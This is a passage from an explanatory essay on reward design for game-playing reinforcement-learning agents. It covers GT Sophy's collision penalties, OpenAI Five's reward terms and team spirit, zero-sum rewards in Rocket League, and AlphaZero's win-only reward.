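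The agent's estimate of risk also depended on its training opponents. Copies of GT Sophy all brake at about the same point, whereas a human may brake a fraction of a second earlier. An agent that has raced only against copies may run into the human's car and receive the penalty. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained the agent against a mix of earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers.

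Sony AI compared this mixture with two alternatives, training five agents on each with the same reward terms and racing them against GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive because those drivers behaved too much alike. They scored moderately and caused many collisions. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept too far away and lost races.

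Practice also improved scores in the team races. An agent can use an opponent's slipstream to overtake only if that opponent is in the right place on a long straight, which may never happen in a race, so the researchers set up such situations deliberately. Without these exercises, the average team score fell from 19.73 to 18.57. When they also stopped balancing the kinds of experience in each training batch, it fell to 16.73, a drop about 60% as large as the one from removing the passing term.

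In July 2021, GT Sophy beat three top drivers in time trials, by 0.2 seconds on Maggiore and by more than a second on the other two tracks. But in the team event, four GT Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers, 70 points to 86. The agents received two collision penalties and a warning, and the human drivers one penalty. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) attributes the defeat to the agents' weak tactics when racing among several cars at high speed on Sarthe, where points counted double.

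At the rematch in October, GT Sophy won by 104 to 52 and took the first two places in every race. By then, the researchers had enlarged the network, improved the training and the opponents, and made small changes to the observations and rewards, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. GT Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact on Sarthe, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

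### The exchange rate between two weights

Any weighted sum of reward terms determines how much of one term is worth giving up for another. If terms A and B have weights w_A and w_B, losing one unit of B increases the total reward if the agent gains more than w_B/w_A units of A in return. Designers can check a reward function by calculating these ratios and asking whether they would accept the trades.

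*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a simple example from a driving simulator. An agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 each time it collides or leaves the road, but it can continue afterwards. If reaching the goal requires one collision, the agent still scores 0.25 before discounting, which is better than the 0 it would get by avoiding the collision and never arriving. If it requires two, the agent scores −0.5 and would do better not to arrive.

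A collision penalty can also understate how much reward an agent loses by crashing. In *SceneFactory* (2026), another driving simulator, a collision deducts 6 points and each metre of progress along the route earns 2, so the penalty alone equals three metres of progress. But a collision also removes the agent from the road and ends its rewards. If the agent could have driven another 100 metres, it also loses the 200 points it would have earned, and the total loss equals 103 metres of progress. This loss shrinks as the agent approaches its destination because less future reward is at stake.

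GT Sophy's any-collision penalty applies at each step in contact, so half a second of contact is penalized five times as much as a brief tap. As with the continuous terms in Rocket League, doubling the number of decisions per second would double the total penalty, but it would not change the total reward for progress.

Two reward functions that seem almost identical can lead agents to balance gaining places and avoiding collisions differently. Ma and colleagues took two poorly performing reward functions written by a language model and adjusted their weights to match a better one. The rewards then agreed almost perfectly on a set of recorded driving. But in one case, the retrained agent gained places and had more collisions than the agent trained with the better reward function. Small differences in reward that hardly matter on average may matter a great deal in the few moments when an agent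 must choose between passing and avoiding a collision.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Sometimes no weighting of the reward terms produces the compromise the designer wants. Suppose a racing team can choose among three driving styles, with these average results per race.

| Style | Team score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Timid | 10 | 0 |
| Measured | 14 | 4 |
| Aggressive | 22 | 8 |

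The designer prefers the measured style and rewards the team with its score minus λ for each collision. The measured style beats the timid one only if 14 − 4λ is more than 10, so λ must be below 1. It beats the aggressive one only if 14 − 4λ is more than 22 − 8λ, so λ must be above 2. No λ satisfies both conditions. The aggressive style earns the most reward when λ is below 1.5, and the timid style earns the most when λ is above 1.5.

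This happens because the measured style gains only 4 points from its first four collisions, while the aggressive style gains another 8 from the next four. A weighted sum subtracts the same amount for every collision, so if the first four raise the total reward, the next four do too. Near λ = 1.5, a small change in the weight also causes a sudden change in behavior. The researchers similarly got timid and then reckless agents, although they changed the form of the penalty as well as its size.

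One fix is to penalize each collision more than the one before. With a penalty of 0.2 times the square of the number of collisions, the styles score 10, 10.8 and 9.2, so the measured style scores highest. As with a cap, the agent needs to observe how many collisions it has already had.

### Limits, thresholds and priorities

A designer can also set a limit and let the agent maximize its score within that limit. If the team may have at most four collisions in any race, it will choose the measured style. The designer doesn't have to decide how large the penalty for a collision should be, and can state the rule in terms a steward would recognize.

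Constrained reinforcement learning usually applies the limit to the average instead. A common method still subtracts λ for each collision, but adjusts λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the recent average number of collisions, d is the limit, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent has too many collisions, the price rises. If it has fewer than the limit allows, the price falls.

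In the racing example, this method makes the team alternate between aggressive and timid driving instead of finding the measured style. Suppose the limit is 4, η = 0.05 and λ starts at 1.4. The team drives aggressively and has eight collisions, so λ rises to 1.6. It then drives timidly and has none, so λ falls back to 1.4. Over repeated races, the team averages four collisions and 16 points a race, compared with 14 points for the measured style. But half the races contain eight collisions, which is what the designer wanted to prevent. An average limit is better suited to quantities that build up gradually, such as fuel use, than to incidents that judges assess one race at a time.

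A threshold term is a softer version of a limit. It penalizes only what exceeds a chosen level. The designer has to expect the agent to use the whole allowance, because if four collisions are allowed, a race with four is penalized no more than a clean one.

Ma and colleagues used thresholds to evaluate agents, not to train them. They counted an agent as finishing last if it spent more time in contact with other cars, or more time off course, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. This prevented a fast but reckless agent from looking successful. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it also meant all five GT Sophy agents passed automatically.

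A priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, compares the most important measure first and uses the next only to break ties. The team chooses the timid style if avoiding collisions comes first, because no number of points can make up for one collision, and the aggressive style if the score comes first. A strict ordering is therefore too extreme for most racing decisions, but it becomes useful when the first priority is a threshold, such as at most four collisions, and the second is the score.

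| Rule | Style chosen |
|---|---|
| Score minus 1.4 per collision | Aggressive |
| Score minus 1.6 per collision | Timid |
| Score minus 0.2 × collisions² | Measured |
| At most four collisions in every race | Measured |
| At most four collisions on average | Half timid, half aggressive |
| Fewest collisions first, then score | Timid |
| Score first, then fewest collisions | Aggressive |

### Choosing a compromise after training

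GT Sophy's researchers trained with a weighted sum but didn't rely on it to settle the final balance. The agent's skills kept fluctuating late in training, so they saved thousands of policies and compared them. They first kept only the policies on the Pareto frontier. A policy is on this frontier if no other saved policy beats it on lap time, time off course or collisions while at least matching it on the other two. In the racing example, all three styles are on the frontier, so a person could choose the measured one if training had produced it.

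The team tested the remaining policies on particular skills and entered them in a tournament. A committee studied the results, and test drivers raced against the finalists. For the start on Sarthe, where eight cars accelerate together into a chicane, the team chose a policy that handled heavy traffic well, then switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres. Another referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* considered this selection process crucial to the system's success. A comparison of reward functions that ignores it would overstate how much the reward weights contributed.

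More recent work tries to make the compromise easier to state or change. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on people's preferences between pairs of recorded drives, so the designer could judge whole drives instead of choosing a weight for each reward term. In Gran Turismo 7, this method captured distinct driving styles better than the standard way of learning from such preferences.

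Another method, Residual-MPPI, leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a planner that adjusts the policy's actions to a new preference, such as driving more conservatively or staying on course. Sony AI reports that it needed as few as 100 laps of data to customize GT Sophy, compared with 80,000 laps for a method that trains a correction by reinforcement learning.

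## Rewards in games with opponents and teammates

GT Sophy's passing term made one car's gain another car's loss, but it covered only distance on the track. In a team game, the designer has to decide for every reward term whether opponents lose what a player gains, and how much of that gain teammates share.

OpenAI addressed both questions for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Five copies of one neural network control the five heroes, and each copy makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game.

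The researchers wrote the reward function at the start of the project, using what team members knew about the game, and made only small changes later. When the agent began to beat amateur teams, OpenAI (2018) announced it and published an earlier list of weights. The table compares the main entries and, for buildings, gives the total reward for destroying one from full health.

| Reward term | Who receives it | Earlier list | 2019 paper |
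|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, per unit | One hero | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Gold gained, per unit | One hero | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Health, for a full bar | One hero | 2 | 2 |
| Mana (energy for abilities), for a full bar | One hero | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Killing an enemy hero | One hero | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Dying | One hero | −1 | −1 |
| Last hit (the killing blow on an enemy creep, a minor computer-controlled soldier) | One hero | 0.16 | −0.16 |
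| Deny (the killing blow on a friendly creep) | One hero | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Outermost tower | Whole team | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Barracks | Whole team | 6 | 6 |
| Ancient | Whole team | 7.5 | 5 |
| Winning | Whole team | 2.5 | 5 |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | Whole team | – | −2 |
| Leaving the assigned lane | One hero | −0.02 | −0.15 per second |

The rewards for attacking the ancient and winning the game add up to 10 in both versions. In the earlier list, the agent earns 5 for damaging the ancient, 2.5 for destroying it and 2.5 for winning. In the 2019 version, it earns 5 for the damage and 5 for the win.

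The researchers added the lane penalty because the agents had started moving as a group of five along one of the map's three lanes, which won fights but gave up the resources in the other two. During training, they assigned lanes at random and penalized agents for being in the wrong one. At the 2019 weight, about seven seconds in the wrong lane reduced the reward by as much as a death. An ablation later showed that the assignments had made little difference.

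A bug also gave OpenAI's agents a large penalty for reaching level 25. The version that had beaten amateur teams contained this bug, so good results against people don't show that a reward function is free of mistakes.

### Double counting

A negative weight for killing an enemy can make sense even though kills help a team win, because the agent already receives reward for the gold and experience a kill brings. Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 250 experience, worth 1.8 and 0.5 points of reward. The kill term reduces the total from 2.3 to 1.7, so the agent still gains from the kill but has less reason to neglect a tower to chase an enemy.

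The same correction explains why the last-hit weight in the 2019 paper is negative. Berner and colleagues put the total reward for a last hit at about 0.4 after subtracting 0.16, so the gold and experience must be worth about 0.56. In the earlier list the weight is positive, which would make the total for the same creep 0.72. The researchers may have changed the weight, or one of the lists may have the wrong sign.

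A designer can find such overlaps by adding up every term that one event triggers. For a kill, these terms include the victim's losses, which are 1 point for dying and the value of any lost health. The killer's team benefits from these losses if the opponents' reward is subtracted from its own.

### Health and buildings

OpenAI Five's health term gives more weight to health when the hero has little left. If x is the hero's health as a share of the maximum, its value is

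(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

and the agent receives twice the change in this value. Falling from full health to 75% loses 0.25 points, while falling from 25% to zero loses 0.93. The agent therefore has a good reason to retreat when it is nearly dead, but not after every scratch. Healing restores what damage took away, so an agent can't farm the term as the Bulbasaur agents did in Pokémon Red. The researchers chose the formula once and never tuned it.

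The building terms also reward gradual progress. In the earlier list, a standing building is worth its weight multiplied by (1 + 2 × its share of health). The outermost tower has a weight of 0.75, so it is worth 2.25 at full health and 0.75 just before it falls. An attack that removes half its health earns 0.75 even if the attackers then retreat. Two-thirds of the reward comes from damaging the building and one-third from destroying it. The 2019 paper keeps this split for every building except the ancient.

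Berner and colleagues say they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that the guarantees of potential-based shaping don't apply. For example, the agent gains reward when it receives gold but loses none when it spends gold or drops it on dying. If spending counted as a loss, the agent would be penalised for buying useful items, but rewarding only gains can change the best policy.

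### Subtracting the opponents' average

After adding up the terms, the researchers subtract the opposing team's average from each hero's reward. If ρᵢ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ₑ is the average of the five enemies' rewards, the hero receives

ρᵢ − ρ̄ₑ

Each team's total falls by the other team's total, so the ten rewards add up to zero. Such a reward is called zero-sum.

Subtracting the opponent's reward from the agent's own prevents the two sides from cooperating to collect reward, which otherwise happens easily in self-play. *RL2*, a student project by Raman, Chillale and colleagues (2025), trained Rocket League agents in episodes that ended only after a goal or 30 seconds without a touch. In some episodes, both agents simply kept touching the ball. If each touch earns w and each agent touches the ball 50 times, each earns 50w. With the subtraction, each earns nothing, and either could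 do better by scoring.

The subtraction stops agents from farming a bad term together, but an agent can still gain by farming it more than its opponent does. If one agent touches the ball 50 times and the other touches it ten times, the first gains 40w.

Subtracting the opponents' reward also rewards defense without a separate term. If each enemy would gain 2.25 for destroying a tower, each defender would lose 2.25, so saving a tower that the enemies would otherwise destroy is worth 2.25 to each defender. To reward defense directly, a designer would have to define what counts as a save, and the agents might learn to let enemies approach so that they could make one.

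A zero-sum reward can still differ from winning. While debugging, a member of the OpenAI team found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unaltered version, though its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues think training had not found this improvement because it optimized the shaped reward rather than the win rate.

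### Team spirit

The second adjustment sets how much of each reward a hero shares. With team spirit τ, between 0 and 1, hero i receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρ̄ is the average reward of its own team. At τ = 0, every hero keeps what it earns. At τ = 1, all five receive the average.

If one hero earns 1 point and nobody else earns anything, the team average is 0.2. At τ = 0.2, the hero keeps 0.8 of its own point and receives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from the average, for a total of 0.84.

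| Team spirit | Hero that earned 1 | Each teammate | Each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 0.97 | 0.224 | 0.194 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The team's total is always 1 and the opponents' total is always −1. Team spirit only changes how the reward is divided, but the division can determine whether a hero makes a sacrifice. Suppose a hero can die, losing 1 point, to let a teammate earn 3. At τ = 0.2, the hero's reward is −0.84 + 0.12, or −0.72, so it refuses. At τ = 0.97, the reward is −0.224 + 0.582, or about 0.36, so it accepts. The hero gains from the sacrifice when τ exceeds about 0.71.

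The eventual goal for a team is τ = 1, but sharing rewards completely makes it hard for a beginner to learn from its own actions. If the five heroes' rewards are independent and have equal variance, four-fifths of the variance in a hero's shared reward at τ = 1 comes from its teammates. The hero then needs about five times as much experience to measure the effect of its own choice as it would at τ = 0. At τ = 0.2, it needs only about 1% more than at τ = 0.

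OpenAI therefore raised team spirit (τ) during training, from 0.2 to 0.97 according to the earlier list and from 0.3 to 1 according to the 2019 paper. In an ablation, agents that shared no rewards improved fastest at the start, but agents with τ at 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them. The agents were still well below the final agent's level when the test ended. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later in training but did not test this. When they trained a second agent from scratch, it reached OpenAI Five's level with τ at only 0.8.

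That second agent had trouble with an item called Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can then pick it up. As the agents began to use it, their skill declined. When the researchers removed the item, the agents kept improving. In the original training run, OpenAI had introduced the Rapier only after team spirit reached 1. The researchers suspect that a valuable item changing hands made the rewards too variable for the value function to learn, and that full reward sharing had hidden this problem in the original run.

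Rocket League designers use the same method. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), Lucy-SKG's reward includes team spirit to encourage coordination. Zealan's guide warns that without sharing, teammates may fight each other for the ball, and it also recommends starting team spirit low and raising it to 1. Sharing adds less noise in Rocket League because the teams are smaller. Under the same assumptions, complete sharing in a team of two only doubles the experience a player needs.

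### Scaling by game time

Heroes become far more powerful during a game of Dota 2. One that struggles to kill a single creep at the start may kill a whole group with one ability later. Late in the game, the same weights therefore produce much more reward, and training would concentrate on that stage even though a bad start is hard to recover from. The third adjustment multiplies rewards at time T by

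0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

The factor is 1 at the start, 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and about 0.1 after 45. If a hero earns 2 points a minute at the start and 12 a minute after 40 minutes, scaling reduces the later rate to about 1.6.

Scaling also makes the agent value delayed rewards slightly less relative to immediate ones, because the scaling factor and the discount both shrink a reward over time. The scaling factor halves every 13.6 minutes. With a discount half-life of five minutes, the longest OpenAI reported in 2018, the effective half-life is about 3.7 minutes.

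The two published versions treat winning differently. In the earlier one, the factor applies to every reward, so the 10 points for destroying the ancient and winning shrink to about 1 by the 45th minute. In the 2019 version, the reward for winning or losing keeps its full value, so the same victory earns about 5.5 points. Under that version, a win is worth more than twice as much as an outermost tower at the start of the game and about 22 times as much after 45 minutes. This suits a game in which towers matter mainly as steps towards the ancient. The detailed terms still contributed a lot to learning, since an agent trained only on wins learned far more slowly.

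### Which terms should be zero-sum?

OpenAI subtracted the opponents' average reward from each agent's total reward, and some Rocket League designers do the same. *Ripple*, a description of a Rocket League bot by one of the makers of Nexto, reports that any positive reward for one team brings an equal negative reward for the other. Zealan says that every good bot has used zero-sum rewards to some extent, but considers it overkill to apply them to every term, which slowed learning in Zealan's tests.

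Zealan's rule is to make a reward term zero-sum only if the opponent benefits from preventing the behavior it rewards. This includes terms for demolitions, powerful shots and collecting boost, which an opponent can prevent by reaching the boost pad first. The rule excludes terms that teach a player to handle its own car, such as a reward for being in the air.

The reason is that subtracting the opponent's air reward adds noise. If an agent can't affect how often its opponent jumps, the subtraction doesn't change which action is best and only makes the agent's reward vary with the opponent's jumping. If both cars jump independently and equally often, this doubles the variance of the air term. The agent can affect its opponent's boost reward, so subtracting that reward provides useful information.

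With this exception, the total reward is no longer zero-sum. Two cars that both collect an air reward each benefit slightly from a longer game. This hardly matters at the RLGym tutorial's weight of 0.002, but at a larger weight the cars could cooperate to prolong the game.

Some of the disagreement may come from how much the agents could do when reward training began. Zealan's advice is mostly for agents that start by pressing buttons at random, and he finds zero-sum rewards unhelpful until those agents can reach the ball. Ripple could already play, because it had first learned to imitate about 37,000 hours of expert human play. Neither designer has published a controlled comparison.

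A designer can also write the opposing penalties by hand. In *Diversity is Strength* (2023), football agents receive 2 for a win and −2 for a loss, 1 for a goal and −1 for conceding, and 0.2 for gaining possession and −0.2 for losing it. Two teams that keep exchanging the ball therefore gain nothing. The rewards for holding the ball, helping an attack and making a successful slide have no matching penalty. Like Zealan's rule, this scheme penalizes the main contested events, though an opponent would also want to prevent some of the unpenalized ones.

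### Passive play and the penalty for conceding

Even with a zero-sum reward, many Rocket League bots tend not to attack. The *Necto* project page rates Nexto as better than about 99% of human players in each of the main team sizes, but according to Zealan, it often gives the ball away and drifts back to its own goal, where it waits to make a save.

Nexto's passive style may be a sensible response to its training. *Ripple* explains that Nexto learned to wait in goal because this worked against copies of itself. Nexto can react within about 67 milliseconds, while a person needs 200 or more, so it can watch an opponent flick the ball and then move to block it. The Ripple bot therefore has a built-in delay of about 200 milliseconds, which addresses the cause of the passive style without changing the reward.

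Zealan instead reduces the penalty for conceding. If a goal earns g, conceding one loses

g(1 − b)

where b is the "aggression bias", usually about 0.2. With g = 20, the penalty is 16. Suppose an attack has an 8.5% chance of producing a goal and a 10% chance of leading to a goal at the other end. With equal weights, its expected reward is 1.7 − 2, or −0.3, so the agent would rather wait. With the lighter penalty, it is 1.7 − 1.6, or 0.1, so the agent attacks.

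That attack concedes more goals than it scores, which is the drawback of setting b above zero. At b = 0.2, the agent will accept conceding up to 1.25 goals for each goal it scores. It also has less reason to learn to save shots, because a save prevents a loss of 16 instead of 20. Zealan accepts this to get the agent to explore attacks it would otherwise never master, and changes b according to how aggressively the bot is playing. Lowering b towards zero later would restore the proper value of a goal, and an agent with more practice at attacking might still attack when it should.

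If the designer applies the zero-sum subtraction to the reduced penalty, the reduction also disappears. When one car scores in a one-against-one game, it earns 20 and its opponent loses 16. Subtracting the opponent's reward gives the scorer 20 + 16 = 36 and the opponent −16 − 20 = −36, which removes the bias. The weights of 10 and −3 that Moschopoulos and colleagues chose would become 13 and −13 under a full subtraction.

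The table shows the average reward when two equally good agents play until one scores, compared with 0 if they stall until time runs out.

| Goal and conceding weights | Average without subtraction | After subtraction | Average with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and −16 | 2 | 36 and −36 | 0 |
| 20 and −20 | 0 | 20 and −20 if already counted as a zero-sum pair | 0 |
| 20 and −30 | −5 | 50 and −50 | 0 |

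Both agents gain from an open game under the lighter penalty and from avoiding a decisive result under the heavier one. Either penalty again gives them a common interest, but this time the designer intended it.

A penalty can also make agents more aggressive if it applies to something other than conceding. Raman and colleagues penalized an agent whenever the ball's location and possession favored its opponent, so an agent that waited in goal lost reward immediately. They report that their agents challenged for the ball more, but they published only video clips of this behavior, with no measurements.

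### When losing costs more than winning earns

Wang and Soatto tested a heavier penalty for bad outcomes in *MiniHedgemony*, a 2025 student project at Stanford. They built a simplified version of Hedgemony, a wargame about allocating defense resources that the research organization RAND designed for planners. An attacker and a defender choose their actions simultaneously on each of 20 turns. Another version of the reward followed the game's own scoring, and a third penalized the agents for taking actions.

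Each side first practised for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, then trained against saved copies of the other side. With the game's own scoring, later agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. With either of the added penalties, the agents became passive and many games ran out of time. In some training runs, both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing.

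Wang and Soatto think the added terms rewarded caution a second time. Hedgemony's rules already reward players for saving resources and preparing for several possible attacks, just as gold in Dota 2 already rewards a kill. OpenAI corrected for the overlap in Dota 2 with a negative weight, while the penalties added in MiniHedgemony encouraged even more caution.

Wang and Soatto tested only heavier penalties, so their experiment doesn't show that reducing a penalty improves play. The penalized agents never learned stably enough for a fair comparison of their strategies, so a gentler penalty or different training settings might have worked. Wang and Soatto's results complicate Zealan's view that defending is easier to learn than attacking. With the ordinary scoring, attackers improved about 1.8 times as much as defenders for the same amount of training, perhaps because a defender has to prepare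 for many plans and an attacker needs only one that works.

Self-play can make agents too aggressive as well as too passive. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an earlier agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game, became too aggressive and easy to exploit when trained without shaping. A version with potential-based shaping won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one. Zealan's aggression bias would not have fixed the unshaped agent, because it corrects for passivity.

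## Rewarding only the result, and phasing out the other terms

Any reward term a designer adds can have side effects, such as boats that circle for points or wargame agents that won't attack. The simplest remedy is to reward only the result. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. They would reward a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for taking pieces might take them even when doing so loses the game.

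Suppose a win is worth 5 and a loss −5, and each capture earns the piece's usual value (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook). An agent that takes a queen and a rook but is then checkmated earns 14 − 5 = 9 points, while one that ignores both pieces and delivers checkmate earns only 5.

### AlphaZero's reward

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no other terms (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It knew the rules but started from random play. After nine hours of training on chess, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

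Stockfish judged positions by a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as the pieces on the board, king safety and pawn structure. AlphaZero learned to judge positions from the results of its games. However, their match does not isolate the effect of the reward, because AlphaZero also used a different search method and different hardware.

A result-only reward also needs little redesign for a new game. Silver and colleagues used nearly the same settings for all three games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

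The designer still has to decide what a draw is worth. Suppose a cautious player wins 20% of its games, draws 75% and loses 5%, while a bold player wins half and loses half. With AlphaZero's values (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss), the cautious player averages 0.15 and the bold one 0. With the points used in football leagues (3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss), the cautious player averages 1.35 and the bold one 1.5.

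### What made it workable

AlphaZero always played against its own latest version, so the two sides were equally strong. If an untrained agent played Stockfish instead, it would lose practically every game and receive −1 whatever it did. Against an equal, a slightly better move has a real chance of changing the result, and the opponent improves only as fast as the agent does.

AlphaZero also got far more from each game than one number. Before every move in training, it ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Training then adjusted its neural network to reduce

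(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. Here z is the result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, πₐ is the share of simulations that chose move a, and pₐ is the probability the network gave to that move. The first part teaches the network to predict results. The second teaches it to choose the moves that the search preferred, so an 80-move game provides one result but 80 separate lessons about moves.

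This kind of search needs an exact model of the game, which the rules of chess provide. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents learned without search.

Finally, board games are short and quick to simulate. Berner and colleagues say a typical chess game lasts 80 moves, while a game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, played on 5,000 specialised processors. The same number of five-minute Rocket League matches would contain 198 billion decisions per player, about 200 times the number of steps in Lucy-SKG's training.

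### How little one result can teach

In car football, two beginner agents may produce no result to learn from. If they score in only one match out of 1,000 and the rest end 0–0 with a reward of 0, each agent makes about 4.5 million decisions for every match that gives it a nonzero reward. Dota 2 is easier in this respect because one side always wins, even if both play badly.

An agent must also work out which decisions helped it win. Suppose a choice that comes up once in each Dota 2 game raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the better option earns 0.02 more on average, but the result has a standard deviation of 1. The agent needs about 20,000 games with each option before the difference is twice its standard error. At 45 minutes a game, those 40,000 games take about 3.4 years to play.

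Now suppose the better option also earns 0.5 more points for damaging a tower, and that this reward has a standard deviation of 1 as well. The agent then needs only 32 games with each option. But it learns from those games which option damages towers more, so the designer has to be right that damaging towers helps the team win.

Whether 3.4 years is too long depends on the computing power available. According to OpenAI, its Dota 2 agents played 180 years of games a day, so they could play 3.4 years of games in about 27 minutes. But an agent must learn about thousands of decisions, and many of them change the chance of winning by much less than one percentage point.

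### OpenAI's win-only experiments

OpenAI trained agents on wins and losses alone in two versions of Dota 2. In the first, a one-against-one game, the usual reward included terms for kills and last hits. Without those terms, the agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway. It still reached semi-professional level, with a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one agent.

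Berner and colleagues later ran a small experiment with the full five-against-five game. The win-only agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. A hand-written program that could defeat beginners was rated about 105, and the agent that beat the world champions was rated 254. A difference of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games, so the win-only agent beat the hand-written program consistently. This surprised the researchers, but the agent needed much more experience than one with the shaped reward.

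The win-only agent seemed to play less effectively early in the game, but it had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. One would expect this if it is harder to learn how a decision affects the result when many other decisions come between them.

The researchers also had to raise the discount factor from about 0.9993 to 0.99996. At the start of the game, a win 45 minutes away counts for less than a millionth of its full value under the lower discount factor and a little under half under the higher one. The experiment therefore compares two combinations of reward and discount factor, and we can't tell how an agent with the shaped reward would have done with the higher discount factor.

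A longer training run can sometimes replace a reward term. OpenAI used a special reward to teach its one-against-one agent "creep blocking", in which a hero slows its own soldiers by standing in their way. A team member later left a two-against-two agent training while he was on vacation, and it learned creep blocking without that reward.

### Exploiting the result itself

An agent rewarded only for the result can't earn reward by repeating touches or captures, but it can still exploit the way the game decides the result. The StarCraft agents that ran away so that the built-in AI would fight for them improved their results without learning to fight.

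Silver and colleagues scored overlong games of chess and shogi as draws when training AlphaZero, which may have given losing players a reason to stall. Suppose a player in a bad position would win 10% of the time by playing on and lose otherwise, for an average reward of −0.8. If it could instead reach the limit half the time by moving pieces back and forth, and lost the other games, it would average −0.5. The rules of chess already allow some draws like this, after repeated positions or 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, but the limit on total game length was part of the training setup. They don't report that AlphaZero learned to stall until the limit.

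A designer also has to decide how to score a game when someone quits. Berner and colleagues let the public play against OpenAI Five online and counted abandoned games as wins for the agent, which made up 3,140 of its 7,215 wins. This scoring is reasonable because people often abandon games they are losing. But if the agent had trained under the same rule, it would have been rewarded for anything that made people quit, even when it was behind.

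### Changing the terms in stages

A designer can also use extra terms to help an inexperienced agent learn, then reduce or remove them. Potential-based terms can stay, since they don't change which policy is best. Most other terms do, so they are more useful early in training than late.

One recipe for Rocket League agents changes the reward as the agent learns each skill. The weights it gives for the second stage are only examples.

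| Stage | Terms and weights | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the ball | Touch 50, speed towards the ball 5, facing the ball 1, being in the air 0.15 | To hit the ball often and keep jumping |
| Scoring | Goal 20, ball speed towards the goal 2, speed towards the ball 1, facing the ball 0.1, touch much lower | To push or shoot the ball into the goal |
| Refining play | Rewards for strong touches, aerial hits and saving boost | To shoot, save and control the ball |

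The first stage has no scoring terms because a car that can't reach the ball would earn them only by luck, which adds noise. The reward for facing the ball stops the car from learning to reverse into it. After a few tens of millions of steps (30 million is about 23 days of continuous play), the agent should be hitting the ball often.

The touch weight then has to fall sharply. If it stayed at 50 while a goal was worth 20, one touch would earn more than two goals.

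The small reward for being in the air keeps the agent jumping before it needs that skill. Without it, a beginner soon stops jumping because driving is an easier way to reach the ball, and it may not rediscover jumping later. The designer can also avoid this without a reward term by listing each jumping action twice among the agent's choices, so that a beginner tries jumping more often. OpenAI had a similar problem when it gave its Dota 2 agents control of new actions. The agents sometimes quickly learned never to use an action, so they never found the few situations where it helped.

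### What happens when the reward changes

After the designer changes a weight, the value function still predicts the old rewards. Suppose an agent touches the ball every five seconds. With a weight of 50 and a discount half-life of ten seconds, its future touches are worth about 145 points. If the weight falls to 5, they are worth 14.5, but the value function keeps predicting 145 until further training corrects it. Ordinary good play therefore earns less than predicted at first, and training may change the policy for that reason alone. To prevent this, the designer can set the policy's learning rate to zero until the value function has caught up.

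A gradual change avoids a sudden error in the value function. The designer can use the reward

R = R_result + βR_added

and lower β slowly from 1 to 0. But the best policy can still change suddenly. With Moschopoulos and colleagues' touch weight of 0.05, a car that pushed the ball forever would earn about 10.8 points at β = 1. A goal worth 10 that is 20 seconds away counts as 2.5. Pushing the ball forever is therefore the better of the two until β falls below 0.23, after which scoring is better. If the agent has only practised pushing, it then has to learn to score with less than a quarter of the original guidance. It is safer to lower β when the agent's results improve than to follow a fixed timetable.

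Raising the discount factor can also shift the emphasis from added terms to the result, even if the reward weights stay the same. OpenAI lengthened the discount half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes during one training run. A win 20 minutes away counts for about one seventy-millionth of its full value with the shorter half-life and one-sixteenth with the longer one.

An agent that continues training after a change keeps its skills, but it may also keep old habits. Berner and colleagues made more than twenty major changes during OpenAI Five's ten months of training and continued from the existing agent each time. They estimate that starting again after every change would have taken 40 months. But a new agent trained with only the final setup used about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five and won more than 98% of its games against it. The changes also affected the game, the agent's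 observations and its neural network, so this result does not show how much harm came from changing the rewards.

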